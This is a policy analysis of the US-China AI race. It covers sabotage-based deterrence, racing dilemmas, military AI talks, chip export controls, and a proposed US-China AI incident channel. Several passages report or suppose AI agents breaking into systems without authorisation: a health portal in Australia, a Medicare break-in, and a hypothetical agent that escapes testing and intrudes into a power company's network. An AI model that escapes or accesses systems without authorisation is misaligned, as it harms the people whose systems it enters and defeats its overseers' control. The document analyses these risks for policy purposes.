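Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They write that most projections give a recursion months or years to reach superintelligence, long enough to notice and disrupt it. They add that deterrence can work even when the line is vague. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how devastating it would have to be. The cyberattack example answers the objection about precision well but the one about monitoring poorly, because everyone notices when a power grid fails, while automated research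 can go on unseen.

#### Can sabotage stop a project?

Hendrycks and Khoja consider current AI projects easy to disrupt because large data centres are hard to hide underground, security at most laboratories is "remarkably lax", and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. MIRI expects sabotage only to delay projects, since developers can go back to a saved copy of a model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges vulnerable to it. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China kept sabotaging each other, which slowed both but stopped neither.

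Suppose a state would gain 100 from a successful AI project and spend 10 on the attempt. The attempt is worth making unless sabotage succeeds more than nine times in ten. If sabotage works only half the time, a rival must also threaten a guaranteed punishment of more than 40 to deter the attempt. The rival would then have to threaten things other than the AI project, which MIRI considers much more likely to lead to escalation.

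Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. It could steer the rival away from the riskiest methods and make it spend money on protection. If the rival continued anyway, other states would have proof of its intentions and could consider "sober next steps", which presumably include war.

Several critics compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that a nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on pre-emption, as in the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. But the 2025 bombing left inspectors unable to account for Iran's most highly enriched uranium. If attacks on data centres similarly made AI projects harder to track, states would lose the visibility that MAIM needs.

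Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the think tank RAND object that bad intelligence could lead states to strike too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, with or without MAIM. They are right if states would resort to sabotage anyway, but a published doctrine that makes sabotage respectable could make it more common.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds one clear advantage in mutual deterrence, which slows both sides, whereas a race would speed them up. But the paper also gives a reason to doubt that the slowdown would be permanent. If laboratories became very resistant to cyberattack, only missiles would remain as a threat.

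MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to advanced chip factories or large concentrations of compute, which outsiders can monitor more easily. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement. These make MAIM a reciprocal arrangement, with sabotage as the penalty for breaking it.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman say the argument for racing rests on two assumptions: that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They grant both assumptions and argue that three dangers of racing follow from them.

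If superintelligence can defeat a nuclear deterrent, a state racing to build it gives its rival a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The rival would hold back only if it didn't understand the stakes, couldn't see the project, or expected to win the race itself. A rival that didn't understand the stakes wouldn't be racing. The project is unlikely to stay hidden, since even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. And if the rival expects to win, the race is so close that neither side has time for caution. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also predicts that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

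A decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in capability, because a gradual advance would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. A sudden jump would also increase the risk of losing control of the AI, since researchers would have the least time to develop ways to control it.

Whoever controlled a system able to overwhelm foreign armies could also overwhelm domestic opponents, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

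Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Their example gives each state these payoffs:

| A state's own choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10p, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better when p is above 1/9, or about 11%, so even rough verification would be enough.

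The result depends on the assumed value of 2 for racing while the rival holds back. If that value is w, the required probability is 1/(11 − w), which rises to 50% when w is 9. When w is 10 or more, no verification is enough.

A defender of racing would therefore do best to reject the premise that governments care most about survival, which Katzke and Futerman assume without argument. A government that wants dominance for its own sake, or is confident it can control the technology, may prefer winning alone to a mutual halt. Their argument also fails if only one government has this preference, because the other must then fear being left behind.

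Another defender might argue that AI will strengthen armies gradually, as electricity did, rather than give one country a decisive advantage. This position avoids the trap but removes the reason for a crash programme. The January strategy fits it better, and Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman's optimism about verification is the weakest part of their paper. They expect inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project from most civilian AI, partly because such a project would need the very largest data centres. But if general models keep improving at everything, as MIRI expects, a superintelligence project may look like an ordinary commercial one. They concede that verification would also be harder if training could be spread across many sites or needed far less compute.

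### Common rules for armies

Governments have tried to agree on rules for military AI, but their efforts have not ended the race. The Netherlands and South Korea started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which produce non-binding declarations.

| Summit | Endorsed by | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Israel attended but didn't sign, and Russia wasn't invited |
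| Seoul, 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States | China |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of 85 states attending | The United States and China |

The United States declined to sign in February 2026, four weeks after the AI-first strategy. China had signed only the first and vaguest of the three texts. Support from both powers ended before anyone proposed binding rules or inspections.

The talks on autonomous weapons are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Not all of them use AI, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes.

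Before the review conference in Geneva in November 2026, government experts had agreed on possible elements of an instrument but not on whether it should be binding. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled.

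On 21 November the parties gave the experts two more years to write an instrument and recommend its legal status. That is progress, since a text now has a deadline, but it falls well short of the negotiations on an instrument that 163 states had requested a month earlier at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

Supporters could leave the forum and write a treaty among themselves, as the opponents of landmines did in 1997. The rules would be stronger, but the main producers probably wouldn't join. Even a universal ban would have little effect on the frontier race, because it would govern the use of weapons on the battlefield rather than the competition to train the most capable model. The same is true of the understanding on human involvement that the United States and China reached in November.

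### Armed groups and criminals

Military-first policy could still reduce misuse by people who don't work for any state. A laboratory that keeps out foreign spies will probably keep out criminals as well, and a government that expects to use a model in war has a strong reason to guard it. But Hendrycks and Khoja found that security was still lax in September 2025, well into the race, so rivalry hadn't been enough to fix it.

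MAIM asks states not to harden their AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a serious escalation, which could also leave openings for thieves. A careful government might protect a model's parameters from theft while leaving the data centre exposed to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* pairs deterrence with efforts to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, an aim that the United States and China could share. But each would find it harder to pass on warnings while preparing to sabotage the other's computers.

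Weapons that states develop also spread to others. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency. Within weeks, attackers probably working for North Korea used it in WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals. The UN human rights office warns that armed groups and criminals could also get autonomous weapons that target people increasingly easily unless states prohibit them, Anews reports. Faster military development would give such groups more weapons to steal, buy or copy.

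Some spillover may also help civilians, if armies develop better defences against drones and hacking and share them. No study in this literature measures whether the benefits outweigh the harms. The threat of sabotage offers little protection against militants who have no data centre to attack, such as the rocket makers in Yemen.

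## Chip export controls and restricted access to models

The United States has so far relied mainly on export controls to hold China back in AI, a less extreme method than sabotage. The controls began in October 2022 and are meant to stop China from buying the chips that train and run frontier AI, or the machines that make those chips. They don't need China's consent, and the countries that the chips pass through have no vote on them.

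### What needs a licence

To export a controlled chip, a company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. The main yardstick for AI chips is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation.

Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training AI, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies that figure in trillions by the bit length, is about 15,800. Since October 2023, data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more have needed a licence for export to China. Some weaker chips with high performance for their size also need one. Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market with a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold for a lower band of controls.

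Nvidia had done something similar under the 2022 rule. That rule applied only to chips that could also exchange data quickly with other chips, so the company sold versions with slower connections in China. BIS responded by replacing the connection test with one for performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains.

Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan. The United States controls their export through its foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to goods made abroad with certain American technology or tools. It has less power over chipmaking machines, because some of the main suppliers are Dutch or Japanese. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) warned that the long-term effect would depend on whether other chipmaking countries joined in. Japan and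 the Netherlands introduced their own restrictions in 2023. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) reports that in December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, to its controls.

### The three-tier rule and its repeal

Controls on China alone left other countries as possible transit points, so by late 2023 exports to more than 40 countries needed a licence. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration went further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered the whole world in three tiers:

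| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured allies | 18, including Japan, Germany and Britain | Almost unrestricted |
| Middle tier | Dozens, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates | A national cap, with more for approved companies |
| Arms-embargoed | China, Russia, Iran and others | None |

Under the US export rule, a company from a middle-tier country that met American security conditions could get more than six times its country's chip cap, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025). The rule also required licences to export the parameters of the most advanced closed models.

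Industry and American allies protested the Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it never did, although the formal repeal did not come until November 2026.

Meanwhile, direct sales to China became easier. In January 2026 BIS began to judge licence applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies because it has the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. Its newer B200 does not, because its TPP is about 36,000. According to ServerNews, a Russian trade site, the seller must show that American customers will still have enough chips, and the exported chips must be available for independent testing in the United States.

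### Chips in other countries' data centres

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them. As the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips (The National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). Operators there bought the chips legally and sold computing time to customers in China.

The Commerce Department moved against this on 16 November 2026, and its rule took effect three days later. According to the department's own text, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule makes two main changes:

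- **Rented computing.** Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre, in any country, needs a licence if they know that it will provide a significant volume of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Foreign subsidiaries of such companies count too. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence.
- **Five more countries.** Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

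Each change has an exemption. Data centres may still run commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, for Chinese companies. In the five countries, companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States need no licence if they meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities, but the department's summary lists only the five countries.

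A "significant volume" is more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 chips, each with the same TPP as an H100, so the threshold is a little over a third of that cluster. It applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. Suppliers have to find out who a data centre's customers are, and if the operator won't tell them, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter controls.

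The rule's legal basis is disputed. BIS now claims that the 2023 controls already covered a data centre if a Chinese company was its main remote user. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations. The rule also leaves a large gap, since Chinese companies can still rent from data centres inside the United States, as The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* notes.

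### How much computing China has

No public estimate of China's AI computing power is precise. Most estimates use H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do as many operations per second.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that China has bought legally, smuggled in, made itself or used remotely, and gets about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. It claims to be accurate only to within a factor of ten, mainly because outsiders don't know the extent of smuggling and remote use. ChinaTalk's companion demand-side analysis estimates that the work Chinese AI systems do needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents. It reaches the same 2.8 million total by assuming that only 20% of China's chips are in use at any time. The total would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%, so the agreement between the two pieces does little to confirm either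 estimate.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates a higher total of 4.6 million now, rising to 8.8 million in 2027. In its forecast, as reported by ServerNews, remote access grows from 1 million to 2.8 million, more than two-fifths of the whole increase. The November rule therefore targets what might have been China's fastest-growing supply. About 65% of the 2027 total would still depend on US-designed chips.

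Smuggling is harder to measure. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, a range too wide to show whether enforcement is improving.

IFP estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for training AI as China. A 2025 count of large AI clusters by the research group Epoch AI found about 75% of their computing power in the United States and 15% in China, but it covered at most a fifth of the world's total. Counting by location also doesn't show who is using the chips, so a cluster in Malaysia that trains a model for the Chinese company ByteDance counts as Malaysian.

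The best evidence that the controls restrict China is its own chip production. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have less than 4% of the total computing power of the chips Nvidia ships. It identifies a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricted in 2024, as the main obstacle. The comparison covers only one Chinese company and does not show how many chips China would make if it could import freely.

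### Cutting off the models

A government or developer can also restrict access to the model. In June 2026 a suspension cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models. If the developer keeps the parameters on its own computers, a restriction like this works immediately and doesn't require tracking chips through ports and shell companies. But restricting users by country is a crude way to stop misuse, because it shuts out a foreign hospital's security team along with foreign hackers and still lets domestic criminals use the model.

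Export law now restricts access to models less than the Diffusion Rule would have. The November rule formally removed the licence requirement for model parameters, so the controls again apply mostly to hardware.

Restricting a closed model helps only until an open-weight model can do the same things. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that two leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, so these figures give a rough idea of both the American lead and how long it takes before anyone can download a model with a new dangerous capability.

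Both figures have limits. Tests can overstate the abilities of a model whose developer trained it for that kind of test, and they may miss weaknesses that matter in real attacks. A developer's best internal models may be well ahead of anything outsiders can test. Measuring a lag also doesn't identify its cause, so it can't show how long the lag would be without export controls.

### What a few months are worth

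IFP puts the overall American lead at about six and a half months, which seems short for a country with 16 times the training compute. IFP attributes this to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) estimates that the lead would be about 13 months without distillation. China rejects American accusations that its companies distil models maliciously.

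These figures also suggest how much tighter controls could achieve. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount of time, each accounts for a little over three of the 13 months. Halving China's training compute would then extend the lead by about three months, though distillation might cancel half of that. The assumption is crude, but it helps explain how a large gap in hardware can go with a small gap in capability.

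The safety case for these restrictions depends on how long a slowdown the lead over China allows. If Chinese companies kept going at full speed, one of the 60-to-90-day waits that Amodei proposes would use up half to three-quarters of a four-month lead, and two would use up all of it. Controls could make a brief slowdown like this possible, but not the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks necessary.

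The United States shows little sign of planning to use its lead to improve safety. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the November rule and said it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". In its AI strategy, the Pentagon orders its staff to go faster.

Controls may also make the rivalry more bitter. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity. If controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, safety would stay at 0.4. Nobody has measured enmity between the two countries in this way, so we can't use the model to tell whether the controls have helped. But an assessment that counts the longer lead as a benefit should also account for any resentment they cause.

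### What has moved, and what may have

The best-documented displacement is to South-east Asia. After the United States also restricted the H20 in April 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance steadily shifted training of their newest models to data centres in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, according to people with direct knowledge cited by the Financial Times. Jacobs relays the report in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*. DeepSeek was an exception because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips. IFP expects China to be using 794 megawatts of AI computing abroad by the end of 2026, with 506 megawatts (64%) in South-east Asia, according to figures relayed by Lebanon24.

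Even this was probably not full displacement. Renting abroad adds costs and leaves a Chinese company dependent on a foreign operator, whose chip supply the United States can threaten. For the US government, a rented chip in Malaysia is safer than a smuggled one in Shenzhen, because an operator can report what it is used for and switch it off. The November rule gives up some of that advantage if it pushes Chinese customers towards smugglers or Huawei, but it is too early to tell whether it will. ChinaTalk recommends that cloud companies check even customers the government does not want to block, because nobody can currently measure how much computing China rents.

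Distillation, if it happens on the scale IFP believes, substitutes an uncontrolled input for a controlled one, as does better software. Chan argues in *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* that scarce hardware gave Chinese companies stronger reasons to improve efficiency, use domestic chips and release open-weight models. She cautions that the difference between Chinese and American companies is one of degree, because American companies also pursue efficiency and open weights.

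If chip controls encouraged Chinese developers to release open-weight models, the effect matters most for misuse, because a policy meant to restrain one state has made dangerous capabilities easier for everyone to get. Whether the controls had this effect is still conjecture. Giving a model away is also a cheap way to win users from richer competitors, and Meta released open-weight models without facing chip controls.

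It is equally hard to say how far the controls have sped up China's own chip industry. Huawei now says its next training chip will arrive in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. But Beijing made self-sufficiency in chips a goal in 2015, seven years before the controls, and would have pursued it anyway. The controls have given Chinese chipmakers a protected home market while depriving them of the tools and memory they need to supply it. So far the second effect looks larger, but that may change, because once Chinese firms learn to make the memory themselves, they will no longer depend on foreign supply.

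### The countries in between

South-east Asian governments have tried to stay neutral and attract data centres from both the United States and China. The November rule determines what kind of AI industry they can have. Their companies can still rent computing from American cloud providers, but the rule hurts "the ambition to be the place where the computing sits", according to an adviser to AI companies quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. He expects delays of months for new projects with Chinese links, and says the rule also affects telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want to own their chips.

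The exemption for American companies therefore has a commercial effect as well as a security one. An American cloud company in Malaysia can install chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Of the three kinds of inclusion set out at the start, Malaysia keeps a share of the benefits, loses some access to the capability and has never had a vote.

The governments have reacted mildly. According to Lebanon24, Malaysia's trade minister told data centres to follow the American rules, but said he had received no documented evidence that their tenants had sent advanced chips on to China. Thailand ordered an assessment, and Singapore opened talks with Washington about access for trusted companies. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) mentions that Malaysia had already announced that data centres would have to disclose their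 chip imports and electricity use. Pressure can thus produce some of the transparency that a treaty would need. But CNA reports that Indonesia has no dedicated export-control law and that Thailand hasn't fully implemented its own.

Buying Chinese chips instead is also risky, because BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach American rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Chinese models are easier to get. The Wire China's *Surrounding American AI from the South* (2026) reports that American models' share of downloads from platforms such as Hugging Face has fallen from 60% to 16% in four years, largely because of cheap Chinese alternatives. The download figures exclude people who use closed models online, so American companies' share of actual use is probably larger. Still, a government that has seen chips and models withdrawn at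 short notice has good reason to prefer a downloaded model, which nobody can switch off.

The United States offers some countries a closer relationship through Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025. It brings together countries important to the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Israel were among the first to sign its declaration, and the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. Like the Australia Group, it is limited to chosen partners and has no inspectors, and China is not a member.

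Membership in Pax Silica has not protected countries from American controls. Singapore is one of the five countries in the November rule. Israeli chip designers can't qualify as "authorized" under that rule, so factories need a licence to deliver some of the advanced chips these companies design, unless BIS has approved the designer individually. Pax Silica gives its members a place in talks about supply chains, but the US government still decides who may have the chips.

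## The United States–China dialogue and incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Each government would admit its own failures in the expectation that the other will do the same. Most frontier developers are in these two countries, but the arrangement includes no other country, not even Australia, where an American AI agent broke into a health portal.

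### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the American delegation, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, wanted to manage particular dangers, while China saw the talks more as a way to steady relations in general. A Chinese press release that August promised a second round, as Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* noted, but it never took place under President Biden.

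In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on one sentence, which affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published it. Neither is known to have planned to give up that control, so the promise required little of them, and it included no way to verify compliance.

Nearly two years later, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone so long without an official dialogue. By then Trump and Xi had revived the idea at their Beijing summit in May 2026 (*China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, Xinhua, 2026). This time trade negotiators did most of the coordinating. An analysis from Fudan University attributes this to the fact that they already met often, and predicts that the talks will lean towards trade questions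 such as export controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became the main American spokesman.

The arrangement is practical, but it lets the same people bargain over chips and safety together. An article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, instead recommends that governments start with a few narrow technical risks and discuss export controls separately, if at all.

The incident channel came out of Xi's summit with Trump in Washington in late September. Before the visit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). By contrast, Global Times' *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-US relationship into action* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should stop guarding against each other in AI and work together to prevent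 its misuse.

Talks between the two leaders have continued alongside US chip controls. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* found no mention of chips in China's account of the meeting.

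The next chance for progress is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi plans to attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November, which may make it harder for him to deliver what he offers there.

### Two texts and an interview

The September agreement on AI takes up three sentences in each government's text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

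| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The disagreement would cause a problem only if someone later argued that the channel is limited to superintelligence in the usual sense.

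Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough to trigger an alert or what each side must tell the other. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that public statements don't explain who would staff the channel or what happens after an alert. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was running or said whether the leaders' hour together in Shenzhen counted as the November exchange.

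Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) also lists, separately from the AI item, a promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

Bessent is the only source for the other reported outcomes. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Ten days later he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes this understanding. China's account, as Global Times (2026) relays it, supports only the broader principle that AI should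 stay under human control. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or be monitored.

Bessent's wording also shifted during the interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him ruling out autonomy for "major military actions", which is much narrower than "any military decisions". Under the narrower version, a drone could still pick its own target in a border skirmish. A human could also count as "involved" by approving a machine's recommendation within seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. The Lima statement covers far fewer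 decisions, but both governments put it in writing.

### What an incident channel needs

Setting up the line would be easier than making the arrangements needed to use it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff.

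A government can warn another about an AI incident only if it knows about the incident. OpenAI took weeks to find the Medicare break-in, and no treaty or hotline would have helped it do so sooner. California's frontier AI law requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but the report goes to a state office. A loss of control counts as such an incident only if it kills or injures somebody, so a break-in that exposed files without hurting anyone would probably not qualify.

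The experts VOA interviewed suggest different thresholds. Triolo thinks the likely trigger is any autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in like the Medicare one would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

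The low threshold would catch near misses, but it could also overload the channel, given how many organisations OpenAI alone has had to notify. With the high threshold, the first message might arrive after the damage, when the victim is already deciding how to respond. One compromise would be for technical staff to exchange a routine log every week and send an urgent alert for anything affecting hospitals, power or the armed forces. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that if nuclear command systems were affected, the news should quickly reach both leaders.

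Protecting secrets is probably the hardest problem, because an honest account of an intrusion reveals how the agent got in and therefore how capable the model is. Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A first alert could leave out most of that information. The victim urgently needs the time of the intrusion, the network addresses involved and a way to confirm that the agent has stopped, but not the model's name or its training methods.

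### An intrusion that looks like an attack

Suppose an AI agent that an American company is testing escapes and breaks into a Chinese power company's control network. Chinese analysts trace the traffic to American servers, and the intrusion looks to them like preparation for sabotage.

Suppose also that, of 100 intrusions like this, the analysts would expect 20 to be accidents and 80 to be deliberate. American officials send a notice after 80% of accidents. After 20% of deliberate attacks they send the same notice as a cover story. All these numbers are invented, but they show what a warning can and can't do:

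1. Accidents produce 16 notices, and attacks also produce 16. A notice therefore raises the chance of an accident from 20% to only 50%.
2. If each notice has to include records that China can match against its own, lying becomes harder. Say false notices follow only 2% of attacks. The chance of an accident after a notice is then 91%.
3. If no notice comes, the chance of an accident falls from 20% to about 5%, because an innocent government would usually have sent one.

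An incident channel without good domestic reporting could make some accidents more dangerous than they would be with no channel at all. If a US company hadn't noticed that its AI agent had escaped, the US government wouldn't know to warn China. Because the channel existed, that silence would look like a sign of guilt.

A useful notice would also offer to give up something a real attacker would want to keep, such as access to the network. For example, the sender could offer to shut the agent down while Chinese engineers watch the traffic stop.

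### What the hotline and the navies' agreement did

The usual precedent for such a channel is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long letter from Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963, and it opened that August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages leave less room for mistranslation. The governments encrypted it with commercially available Norwegian machines so that neither had to reveal its own codes. AI incidents are harder to report safely because the message itself contains secret information.

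The hotline was useful during the Six-Day War of June 1967, when the two sides exchanged about 20 messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson sent aircraft towards it, which Moscow could have taken for American entry into the war, and used the hotline to explain that they were only going to investigate. The message needed in the power-company example is very similar. But leaders could also send falsehoods over the hotline. When President Carter protested over the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited Soviet troops in.

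The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement was meant to prevent incidents, whereas a hotline helps after one has happened. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at close quarters, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations and forbade them to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at its ships. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints, mostly in private.

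Dangerous encounters became much rarer. During the 1973 Middle East war, about 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the Mediterranean without a clash. The agreement couldn't settle disputes over where ships were allowed to go, and in 1988 Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

The closest equivalent for AI would be rules of conduct for agents. For instance, each country could forbid its developers from testing hacking agents that can reach the open internet, or require them to mark test traffic so that a victim could recognise it. The September texts contain no such rules.

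The two Cold War agreements were meant to keep rivals from starting a war by accident, and they seem to have helped. Neither slowed the arms race, and the combined arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s.

China's record with crisis channels is less reassuring than Moscow's. In 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane, American diplomats could not reach a Chinese official by phone for hours. In 2022, China cancelled several sets of military talks in protest at the US House Speaker's visit to Taiwan. The next year, its defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Beijing has sometimes cut off crisis communication as a punishment, whereas Moscow mostly tried to protect it from politics. China could easily do the same to a channel that trade negotiators set up during a chip dispute.

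### Speed against restraint

The main argument for a two-party deal is speed. Trump and Xi took four months to get from agreeing to talk to agreeing on a channel, while the UN talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 and still haven't produced a treaty. Two parties can also monitor each other more easily than 190 can, and neither can free-ride unnoticed.

The two countries should therefore be able to go further as well as faster, but so far they haven't. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by VOA, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He says China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits that would preserve the American lead. The American government hasn't offered any limits that would bind its own companies.

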